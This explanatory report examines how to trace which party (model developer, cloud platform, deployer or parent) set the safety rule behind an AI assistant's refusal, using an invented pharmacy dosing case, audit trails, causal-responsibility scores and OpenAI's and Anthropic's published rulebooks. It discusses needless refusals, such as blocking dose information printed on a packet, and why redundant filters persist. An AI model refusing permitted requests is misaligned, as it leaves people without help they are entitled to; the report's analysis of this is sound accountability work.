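# Tracing who set which safety rule when several parties configure an AI system

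## The parties, the rules each can set, and what it takes to trace one

An AI product often combines the work of several organisations. One company trains a large language model, which is software that generates text in reply to text. Another may run the model on its servers and sell access to it. A third puts it into an app that members of the public talk to. Each party can restrict what the system does, and all the restrictions apply to the same conversation. When the system refuses a request, or answers one it should have refused, someone may want to know whose rule led to that response. Tracing a safety rule means using evidence to find out who set it.

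A "safety rule" here is any instruction, filter setting, permission or contract term that someone wrote to limit what the system does, whether or not the rule is a good one. The term includes filters that stop a stranger from learning to build a bomb or a worried parent from learning the correct dose of a medicine.

### Four roles

The developer trains the model and sets its built-in behaviour. The platform operator, often a cloud company, serves the model to others and can add its own filters and terms. The deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. The user talks to the product and may change some settings. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that once a model is in use, the company that trained it is generally not the one serving it, and neither company is the user. The paper also considers how each party could cheat. A deployer, for instance, can lie about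 which model it is running. This matters for tracing because the party that keeps the records sometimes has a reason to falsify them.

One company can hold several roles. OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT, so for that product it is the developer, platform operator and deployer. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is both platform operator and deployer. If it trains the model further, it also takes over part of the developer's role.

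Other writers divide the parties differently. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, names providers, integrators, deployers and overseers. Its integrators write the prompts and connect the tools, its deployers set policy and fit the system into a workflow, and it has no separate group for cloud platforms. European law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer", so anyone comparing two documents should check who "the deployer" is in each.

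### Where a rule can sit

The deepest place is the model itself. A developer decides how the model should behave, writes that down and trains the model towards it. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how it ranks instructions. Every policy and every instruction gets an authority level. Neither deployers nor users can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping with a bomb, and a further set of safeguards covers users under 18. Defaults give way more easily: a user who asks the model for a roast should generally get one, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. (OpenAI uses "developers" for the firms that build on its models. Those firms are deployers, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls them "operators".)

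In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The division of labour did not change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, except that the principle on controlling side effects moved from the top level, where only OpenAI's document can set rules, to a level that a user can explicitly override.

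Anthropic uses a constitution to train Claude and publishes it in full. Its summary of the document lists three "principals" whose wishes Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on Anthropic's programming interface, and end users. The list does not include cloud companies that resell the model.

These documents are public, but nobody can read the rule as the model learned it. Both companies admit that the learned rule can differ from the published one. OpenAI gives several reasons why its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, including that training lags behind the text and that models can generalise in unintended ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning. The published text is therefore good evidence of what the developer wanted, but weaker evidence of what the model will do.

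A usage policy works differently because it is a contract. Developers and platform operators write these policies and usually make them public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, applies to people using the company's own apps, businesses using its programming interface, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of products that other firms build on Claude. Someone chatting with a shop's assistant may therefore be under the terms of a company whose name never appears on the screen. The contract itself does not block outputs. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, throttle or cut off a customer, and it separately runs real-time safeguards that may block an output. A contract can also lead another party to set a rule. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions clarified requirements for high-risk uses in areas like health and finance,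 and a deployer in one of those fields might add a restriction to its own product only to meet the developer's requirements.

The system prompt is standing text, normally written by the deployer, that the model receives before anything the user types. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) places it in a "prompt stack", a ranking of written instructions by authority. Baseline rules from the company that made the model rank highest, and nobody further down can override them. Application developers and deployers come next and can specialise the model for their purpose within those limits. Users' lasting preferences, such as a chosen writing style, rank lowest. An output can therefore reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see one another's constraints.

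Rules are hard to see even within a single layer of the stack. Most makers of foundation models keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, and many models are instructed not to reveal them. A few companies publish theirs, but companies revise prompts often and at short notice, so an investigator struggles to establish which version was live on a given day. Models also learn the priority ranking of instructions in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Some of the studies in the same review found models following a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher one.

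*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of real system prompts, found 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER or CRITICAL. Of these, 639 concerned how to use tools and 56 concerned harmful content, which suggests that system prompts do not consist largely of warnings about dangerous content. Emphasis is an imperfect measure, because a rule against giving dosing advice can be written without it. Still, an investigator who obtains the system prompt should not count on finding the relevant rule in it.

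Guardrails run outside the model, checking its inputs or outputs, and can block or alter them. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), guardrails have generally used a fixed list of risk categories, but operators keep changing their policies after a guardrail is trained, so newer guardrails have to apply whatever written policy they receive at the time. Platform operators supply ready-made filters, and deployers configure their own on top.

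AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets an administrator in a company's central account impose a guardrail on every other account in the company. This feature became generally available in April 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a company-wide guardrail, an account-wide one and one that comes with the individual request all apply together, and the strictest setting takes effect. The administrator fixes the guardrail as a numbered version, and staff in the other accounts can see that it applies to them but cannot edit it. The technical response to each request includes information about the enforced guardrail, but the person using the finished product sees none of this unless the deployer passes it on.

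Tool permissions limit the actions a system can take, such as opening a customer's file, searching the web or placing an order. The deployer usually sets them in software, and the user may grant or withdraw some, such as access to a calendar. The deployer's engineers can inspect them. Outsiders can easily mistake a missing permission for a refusal on principle. For example, an assistant may decline a question about drugs only because it has no access to a drug database.

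The last settings are those that users, or parents on their behalf, can change. The account holder can normally see them, but the deployer decides which settings exist and what each one does. A parental control might add a sentence to the prompt, or it might turn on a separate filter. The effect of an added sentence depends on the model's other instructions, while a filter can block the answer regardless of how the model responds to them.

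The contents of all these places change over time. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update model weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, and that deployers change their prompts and the documents the model draws on, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later. Any statement about which rules applied therefore needs a date, and often a time of day.

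### The pharmacy example

In this invented case, a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant that it built on a developer's model, and a cloud platform serves the model. A sixteen-year-old customer, using an account that a parent manages, asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, which is printed on the packet. The assistant says it cannot help with that and suggests asking a pharmacist.

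Five rules could each have produced this reply.

| Rule | Who set it | What could show that it existed | What could show that it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about overdose, from training | Developer | The published account of intended behaviour, if it covers the point | Nothing in an ordinary log |
| Self-harm filter | Platform operator | The platform's settings and documentation | The filter's result, if the platform keeps or returns it |
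| Guardrail on dosing questions | Deployer (head office) | A numbered version of the guardrail | The guardrail's result for that request |
| "Do not give dosing advice" in the system prompt | Deployer (app team) | A saved copy of the prompt from that day | Nothing in an ordinary log |
| Restriction on the teenager's account | Parent | The history of the account's settings | Depends on how the app applies the setting |

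The customer reads the same sentence whichever rule was responsible. Two of the rules belong to the pharmacy chain, whose head office and app team may not know about each other's rules. An outsider can reasonably treat the chain as a single party, but the chain has to treat the two teams separately if it wants to fix the problem.

A complaint about this refusal raises four separate questions:

1. Which rules were in force when the customer asked?
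2. Who set each of them, and with what authority?
3. Which one decided the output?
4. Who must answer for it?

People often mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Suppose the chain discloses its system prompt, including the line about dosing. That shows that one rule was in force, but not whether the line had any effect, because the platform's filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model.

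Tracing a rule also means finding out whose authority, if any, was behind it, because the person who typed it is not always the person entitled to make it. An engineer may have added the dosing line on instructions from the chain's chief pharmacist or on a whim after an awkward complaint, and the text would be identical. A parent's authority over a child's account also has a different basis from the platform's contractual right to filter what passes through its servers.

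The other three questions do not settle who must answer for a rule. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a body to which the actor must answer, and object to using the word as a synonym for transparency or liability. Every rule in the pharmacy case could be public without anyone having to justify the refusal. The chain might also have to answer for a filter it never wrote, because it chose the platform and left the filter on.

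### Change records and decision records

Tracing relies mainly on two kinds of record, and organisations often have one without the other. A change record shows who created, altered or removed a rule, and when. A decision record shows which rules the system applied to one request, and what the result was.

In the pharmacy case, a change record might show that on 3 March a named employee at head office extended the dosing guardrail to all painkillers, creating version 4, with the chief pharmacist's approval. A decision record might show that at 21:40 the platform's filter let the customer's question through and version 4 of the dosing guardrail blocked it. The decision record identifies the rule that blocked the question, but not the people behind it. An investigator can use the version number to find the change record, which identifies who set the rule and on whose authority. If the decision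 log gives only "blocked by guardrail", or head office overwrites its guardrail without numbering versions, the investigator has to ask people what they remember.

Even a careful change record may not show who authorized a change. The line Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's changelog gives the new rank of the side-effects principle but no person's name. An outsider can use it to hold OpenAI responsible as a company, but not to identify who inside the company made the choice.

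An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events, kept so that others can later check what happened. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose one for language models that is also tamper-evident, meaning that a later alteration would show. Their design records changes to the live configuration, including prompt templates and tool settings, and records when a guardrail fires. It also records human decisions, such as approvals and waivers of standard controls, with the owner, rationale and scope of each. They give the hypothetical example of a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators have to find out which model version, prompts and settings were live and who approved them. They write that in many real deployments this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration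 files and email threads.

Policy as code makes change records easier to get. An organisation writes a rule in a machine-readable language, rather than leaving it in a manual or a settings screen, and keeps it under version control, so there is normally a record of each edit's author, date and previous wording. A program called a policy engine then evaluates the rule and returns "allow" or "deny". The feature that would let the pharmacy's head office impose its guardrail is close to policy as code. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, an administrator refers to the guardrail in a short structured file and attaches the file to the whole company, a division or a single account. The software then combines the files that apply to each account into one effective policy.

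A transparency report is much less precise. In it, a company periodically describes its practices and publishes totals, such as how many items it blocked, under which headings, and after how many complaints. The pharmacy's platform might report a million self-harm blocks in a year. The customer would learn from this that the filter exists and is triggered often, but she would learn nothing about the refusal on her screen.

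Some decision records identify the individual rule behind a decision. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system whose rules read signals from inside a model while it runs, and whose execution records show which rule caused each refusal. An operator can also run the model once with the rules disabled and work out what any subset of them would have let through. Replaying all six rules in this way matched the results of the deployed policies to within a percentage point. An investigator could use such a tool to examine what would have happened without the dosing rule, which is closer to what a complainant wants to know than a log entry alone.

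Those records cover only the rules in the added module. If the pharmacy's model itself refuses a question, an ordinary log will show the question, the refusal and no filter firing. If the log is complete, the investigator can then rule out the platform's filter and head office's guardrail. The refusal could still come from training, the system prompt, or the parent's setting if the app applies it by adding text to the prompt. All three act inside the model, so the investigator cannot tell them apart from the log. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit for audit trails in general, which establish the order of events but do not show that one caused another.

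Even with a complete log, it can be hard to attribute a refusal to one rule. If the platform's filter and the dosing guardrail both returned "block" for a customer's question, removing either one would still leave the question unanswered.

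## Theory: responsibility when several parties shape one outcome

A refusal that either of two rules would have produced is a small case of what political theorists call the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Dennis Thompson, who later illustrated it with the 2007 banking crisis and the 2010 Gulf oil spill. Thompson also noticed that some people unfairly escape blame while others take blame that is not theirs.

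Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, and she and her co-authors reworked it for machine learning in 2022. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists the four levels at which she had found the problem. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of other people's code. Finished programs then depend on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds a series of teams who frame the task, pick the data, train the model and monitor it, so a bias can enter early and grow at later stages. Many builders also start from a model that somebody else trained, which is itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical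 challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

Their examples mostly concern how people build a model, but with safety rules, more contributors shape the outcome when the model is used. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on who is to blame when AI agents take part in crime, counts the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own text and the effects of its tool calls as separate contributions to one action. A pharmacy manager who explains that "the AI wouldn't answer" mentions none of these contributions, which is what Nissenbaum called scapegoating the computer.

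### Answering to a forum

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A regulator, court, journalist or injured customer can be a forum.

Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. An organisation may count as the accountable actor because it can pay or can explain what happened, even if somebody else made the mistake. In the pharmacy example, the parent wants to know whether her own account setting blocked the question, while a health regulator would want to know who at head office approved the guardrail and why, so a record that satisfies the parent may be useless to the regulator.

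### How far along the chain a party can see

An actor can only explain what it knows. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but it may not know who else is involved. Its knowledge is incomplete even within the horizon, because model makers know little about how customers use their systems, and customers know little about how the makers trained and tested them.

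*Position is Power* (2025), a paper on bias from system prompts, describes the same limited view of written instructions, where each organisation in the chain can see only the prompts it added itself.

Cobbe and colleagues point out that if a firm does not know whom it will have to answer to, it does not know which records to keep, or in what form. The horizon therefore weakens the evidence needed for tracing before anyone complains. They suggest tracking data as it flows between firms, requiring firms by law to disclose who supplies whom, and checking customers' identities and purposes, though such checks reveal only a step or two of the chain.

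Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have made the most ambitious attempt to reconstruct the chain from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, they extract relationships between about 9,700 actors from more than 13,000 public documents, though they note that such documents omit private deals. A map like this can show that a cloud company serves a certain developer's models, but not which filters were on for one pharmacy on one evening. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that the set of firms involved can change from one request to the next.

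### Why "but for" fails

Now suppose an investigator can see every rule. The obvious test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without a given rule. But if the platform's filter and the dosing guardrail would each have blocked the question, removing either one still leaves the refusal in place. The test therefore implies, absurdly, that neither rule caused it.

Researchers who model group decisions mathematically face the same problem. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three agents all vote to kill a cat. None of them had a strategy that would have saved it, so none is "counterfactually responsible". *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls the set of such outcomes a responsibility gap. In its example, two factories can each dump a pollutant into a river, and every outcome in which at least one does so belongs to the gap. This standard assigns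 responsibility even less often than "but for". A factory that pollutes alone is not responsible under it, because that factory could not have guaranteed a clean river while the other was free to dump.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* discusses two ways of filling the gap. When agents act in turn, we can hold responsible the agent whose action removed the last chance of avoiding the harm. If filters run in sequence, that agent is the first filter to block a harmless question, or the last one to let a dangerous answer through. The other way is to assign second-order responsibility to an agent who could have guaranteed that, if harm came, at least one agent would be counterfactually responsible for it. In the pharmacy case, that would be whoever could have given one team the final say over dosing questions and did not.

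Lawyers have their own solution to this problem, the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with a mathematical definition of cause. Under NESS, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The guardrail and the filter both qualify, since each was enough to block the question by itself. That is better than finding that neither caused the block, but the test only shows whether each factor was a cause, not how much it contributed.

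### A score for each rule

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes or no into a number. They start from a looser idea of cause, under which a rule is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on it in some altered situation. (A further condition excludes alterations that create a dependence which was not part of what actually happened.) The degree of responsibility is then

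1/(k+1),

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this rule. A rule that is not a cause scores 0. Their standard illustration is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and scores 1.

Three of the pharmacy's rules apply to the dose question: the platform's filter, head office's guardrail and the app team's line in the system prompt. We assume for now that each would certainly have stopped the question by itself. An investigator must then switch off the filter and delete the line to make the refusal depend on the guardrail. These are two changes, so k = 2 and the guardrail scores 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the filter and for the line.

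In the reverse case, the assistant tells the customer to take a dangerous amount. None of the three parties' checks blocked the answer, though any one of them could have. The outcome depends on head office's failure to block without any other change, so k = 0 and head office scores 1. The platform and the app team also score 1 each.

The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a single total. They also have an asymmetry that should concern anyone who wants to avoid needless refusals. Adding a fourth overlapping filter lowers each party's score for refusing a harmless question to 1/4, but each party still scores 1 for the dangerous answer when a fourth party could also have stopped it. A party concerned only with its own score therefore has little reason to loosen a redundant rule.

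The analysis so far applies when the three rules act together. If the platform's filter runs first and blocks the question, the question never reaches the guardrail or the prompt line. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy's throw is not a cause and scores 0. Suzy's scores 1, or 1/2 if the analyst rules out situations in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. By the same reasoning, the platform's filter scores 1, or 1/3 on the stricter version, and the pharmacy's two rules score 0. An accurate log of the order therefore changes the scores. But the zeros are a poor guide to what needs fixing, because if the platform drops its filter, the guardrail will block the same question.

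The score also depends on what the investigator counts as a separate cause. Two of the three rules belong to the pharmacy chain. If she treats the chain as a single party with a single policy, only two causes remain, and the platform's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although its filter has not changed. She therefore has to report how she divided up the parties along with the score.

Other researchers object that the formula depends only on the smallest group of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which player 3 could have changed the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. All three get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 is in both groups. Similarly, if a harmless question gets an answer only when the platform relaxes its filter and either head office or the app team grants an exemption, the platform is indispensable but scores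 no higher than the other two. The paper's alternative is the Shapley value. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which that player's joining changes the result. The platform then gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, which seems much closer to the truth. Chockler and Halpern concede a related point. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 and the porch collapses under the total, their basic formula gives both 1/2, so they suggest adding weights.

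A more basic difficulty with language models is that applying the formula requires knowing what would have happened in each altered situation. An investigator can often find this out for filters, and five rules have only 32 combinations of on and off. But a line in a system prompt only makes a refusal more likely, and nobody can look up what the model would have done without it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends degrees of responsibility to probabilistic settings and accounts for what each agent was able to do, but the investigator still has to estimate the probabilities by testing the model.

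### From cause to blame

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of a side effect the doctor had never heard of. Chockler and Halpern would give the doctor a degree of responsibility of up to 1. They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it thought possible.

Suppose that before launch the app team thought it 90 per cent likely that another party's filter would catch the dangerous answer, so it did not cover the case in its prompt. If the team was right, no harm follows and its responsibility is 0. If it was wrong, its responsibility is 1. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If head office and the platform were equally confident in the others, all three have a responsibility of 1 for the harm and a blame of 0.1. Each party's omission was decisive but none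 is much to blame, which is an instance of the problem of many hands.

Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care less about what an agent knew than about what it should have known. If the platform's documentation stated that its filter covered self-harm but not dosing errors, and the app team could see head office's settings, then half an hour of reading would have raised the team's blame from 0.1 to 1. Whether that information was available to the team depends on the accountability horizon.

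Using actual knowledge as the standard also gives parties a reason not to look. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that a regulated firm that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance, while one that monitors closely produces the evidence against itself. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two possible standards. Under the first, a party is responsible if it acted freely and actually knew the facts. Under the second, it is responsible if it caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The app team might well be responsible only under the second.

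Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible. They call this firm the "user"; in this report it is the deployer, the pharmacy chain. Microsoft, a large platform operator, funded the research, though the proposal would subject suppliers to more regulation.

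The four grounds often apply to different parties. The platform controls its filter and knows its gaps, but may not know that a pharmacy relies on it for dosing. The chain knows that its customers are buying medicine and could add its own rule, but it cannot inspect the model. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not the setting. Reed and colleagues accept that a failure can come from the interaction of choices that were each reasonable, in which case nobody is fully morally responsible. Their four grounds look more useful for deciding what to investigate than for dividing the blame.

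### The last human in the chain

When nobody upstream accepts blame, it tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the outcome. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for outputs she did not create and may not understand. Cooper and colleagues describe "the human user as scapegoat", citing Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot feature as an example.

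Suppose the pharmacy has a duty pharmacist approve any reply the software flags. She sees the draft and a queue of forty others, but not the rules behind the draft. She approves a wrong dose. By Chockler and Halpern's formula she scores 1, the same as everyone else who could have stopped it. The test of who removed the last chance of avoiding the harm singles her out. Both results are correct about causation, but neither should settle who is to blame, because she had the least time and information of everyone involved.

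Ryan and colleagues want organisations to write down in advance who is responsible for each task and with what resources, so that an inquiry does not start with the last person in the chain. They observe that causal responsibility is generally taken as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. It may not be necessary for legal responsibility, since an employer can be liable for an employee's actions.

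### Making one party answer to the victim

The practical case for making one party answerable to an injured customer, whatever each party's causal share, is that she should not have to wait while experts argue over Shapley values. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was at fault, and would place it on the actors best able to prevent the harm. They argue that otherwise the victim bears the cost of "bad luck". The problem of many hands has also prompted arguments for strict liability, or for liability of the enterprise as a whole, according to Jotwell, an online journal of reviews of legal scholarship.

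American tort law already sets degrees of responsibility aside in some cases. In another version of Chockler and Halpern's rock-throwing example, Suzy and Billy hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If Billy can't pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy under joint and several liability. The accountability horizon gives another reason to set degrees aside, because the customer can see less than any other party, and the pharmacy's name is the only one on her screen.

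The objection is that the law may pick the wrong party. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the then-draft EU AI Act because it could make a downstream firm responsible for how someone else had trained a model. The firm could never comply and would have an incentive to pretend it had, while the developer faced no obligations. Large providers also write the contracts and disclaim liability in them, so a small deployer that pays compensation may be unable to recover it from the provider. These are strong arguments against requiring a pharmacy to certify a model it cannot inspect, but weaker ones against requiring it to compensate its own customer, because it chose to offer her the assistant.

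Compensation is only part of what she might want. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, paying for it and preventing it. A single answerable party can pay her without knowing which filter failed. But to stop the next customer from getting the same answer, somebody has to find the rule that should have caught it and the party that can change that rule. If that party is the platform, the pharmacy will need evidence to persuade it.

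## Published rulebooks and surveys: what each party is told about the others' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rulebooks, so a pharmacy, its customers and a regulator can all check, without needing permission, who is allowed to set which rule. Sometimes this is enough to identify who wrote a rule. If only the developer can set it, nobody needs to search the pharmacy's files for its author.

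### A dosing rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developer instructions come from firms that build on the model, and user instructions come from the people who talk to it. The lowest level holds guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user's request that the model talk like a pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

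OpenAI also places its own defaults at these levels, which shows who may override them. Its rule on medical advice is a developer-level default. The model should give information, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, and it should add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help. A deployer can explicitly override this default, but a user cannot.

In the pharmacy example, instructions at four of the levels could affect the reply:

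| Instruction | Level | Can the pharmacy lift it? | Can the customer lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage or enable self-harm | Root | No | No |
| An extra restriction that OpenAI sends for younger users (invented) | System | No | No |
| Give medical information, not definitive advice | Developer | Yes | No |
| The pharmacy's own line, "Do not give dosing advice" | Developer | Yes | No |
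| Be supportive when someone discusses mental health | User | Yes | Yes |

The reorganisation of 29 October 2026 essentially kept this order, but individual rules can still move between levels, as the one on side effects did. Anyone who applies a table like this to a real conversation therefore needs the version from the day of that conversation.

The medical default gives the assistant little reason to refuse the customer's question, since the maximum dose is information printed on the packet. OpenAI illustrates the default with a user who gets dizzy on standing up. A good reply explains the usual cause and when to see a doctor, while a bad one only gives a diagnosis. In a similar example about buying shares, the bad reply is mostly a disclaimer. An investigator who finds a flat refusal therefore has some reason to suspect the pharmacy's prompt or one of the filters rather than the default,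 but the inference is weak because production models do not fully follow the Spec.

Which rule applies also depends on the rest of the conversation. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the distress and not name a shop. By the same logic, a question about painkillers that follows a remark about despair falls under the root rule on self-harm, which nobody outside OpenAI can lift. Without that remark, the same question falls under a default that the pharmacy can change. A log with only the last question and the refusal would not show which rule applied.

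### Rank goes with the message

To work out which instructions apply, the model should first collect every candidate instruction from the Spec and the conversation. Each takes the level of the section or message in which it appears, regardless of who wrote it. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake.

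Suppose the pharmacy's app applies the parent's restriction by adding a sentence to the conversation. The parent flips the same switch wherever the app puts that sentence, but its placement determines whether the teenager can override it. She cannot override it in a developer message, but she can cancel it in a user message, because her own next message has the same rank and comes later.

The cloud company has no rank of its own. OpenAI reserves system messages for itself, so if the cloud company added text as a developer message, it would have the same rank as the pharmacy's prompt, and the later of the two would take precedence in a conflict. A filter outside the model avoids this problem.

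Message labels are also poor evidence of who wrote a message. OpenAI lets deployers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. So a log can contain a "user" message that the pharmacy's software generated.

Rules can also come from outside the four parties. Normally, text that a tool returns has no authority. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated list of changes, record that the October 2025 version clarified that models may treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. If a drug database returned a dose with a note not to quote it to minors, the database's publisher might have shaped the answer without appearing in the pharmacy's settings.

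OpenAI may insert system messages into a deployer's conversations, and it warns that deployers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of these messages. It also says users may not know about system or developer messages at all.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. A root rule requires it to keep the text of both kinds of message private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. It must not silently apply a higher-level instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the instruction is marked confidential. A customer who asks "Who told you not to answer?" can expect a vague acknowledgement at best.

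OpenAI encourages deployers to mark which parts of their prompts the model may share. In its example, a shop's assistant may tell customers that only in-store staff can approve refunds, but may not reveal its instruction to sound empathetic while turning them down. The pharmacy could mark its dosing line as shareable in the same way by adding one sentence.

OpenAI makes a broader promise for its own consumer products. It says people should be able to see the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and it commits to further disclosure when system messages or local laws change that behaviour significantly. It encourages other firms to follow the same principles but does not require them to. The promise therefore covers someone who asks ChatGPT about a painkiller, but not someone who asks the pharmacy's assistant, which runs on the same model. Mowshowitz found this part of the Spec unchanged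 in October 2026.

### Anthropic's constitution and the usage policies

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on ranks. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators (the deployers) adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further as far as the operator allows. In the constitution's example about medicine doses, Claude might give more latitude to a user who asks about maximum doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors to get round the rules. The pharmacy can therefore influence the answer by describing its setting, and the customer can influence it by explaining who she is.

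Under that version, Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should do this even if it cannot say why. The reply in the pharmacy example meets this standard because it tells the customer that a restriction exists and that she should ask a pharmacist. It does not tell her who imposed the restriction.

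Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 update widened the gap. Relying on judgment may well produce better answers to unusual questions, but it makes refusals harder to trace. With the Spec, an investigator can at least ask which numbered or titled rule should have applied, but if Claude refuses because of a general judgment about who is likely to ask such a question, there may be no single rule to find.

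Usage policies are a separate set of rules, and they can forbid things the model will do. OpenAI explains that the Spec does not specifically address some uses its policies ban, such as spamming and scamming, because the harm lies in what people do with the text afterwards. The Spec also lets a deployer lift the medical default, but OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The model might therefore obey a pharmacy that told it to prescribe doses, even though the pharmacy would be breaking its contract.

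If the pharmacy added the dosing line to its prompt only to meet Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses in health, neither Anthropic's policy nor the prompt would show that. The pharmacy's change record would show it only if someone wrote down the reason.

### What a reader can reconstruct from dated versions

OpenAI puts a date in the web address of each version of the Spec. It also keeps a public change log on the code-sharing site GitHub, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) refers readers to that log. Readers can use the dates and the log to establish quite precisely what OpenAI's published position was on a given day.

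The order of authority, for example, changed on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI renamed the top level from Platform to Root and raised it above System, according to the release notes. The two levels had previously had the same authority. Whether one of OpenAI's own system messages could have displaced a top-level rule may therefore depend on whether the conversation took place before or after the change.

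The key date for the sixteen-year-old in the pharmacy example is 18 December 2025, when OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse to take part in substance misuse and should encourage involving parents or other trusted adults when credible risks arise. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified what it considers appropriate when teenagers treat the model as a companion. An investigator could show that OpenAI had published a policy on teenagers when the customer asked her question. But OpenAI presented the principles as ChatGPT's, and the pharmacy's assistant may have had no information about her age.

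The summaries in the release notes are incomplete. The August entry ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits", so a reader who cares about one sentence has to compare the full texts. The October 2026 reorganisation makes that tedious. Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI moved sections, rewrote many lines and changed the model's name in the text from "the assistant" to "GPT". A simple comparison tool will flag differences everywhere, mostly trivial ones. Mowshowitz had a separate comparison document made and still found the changes piecemeal.

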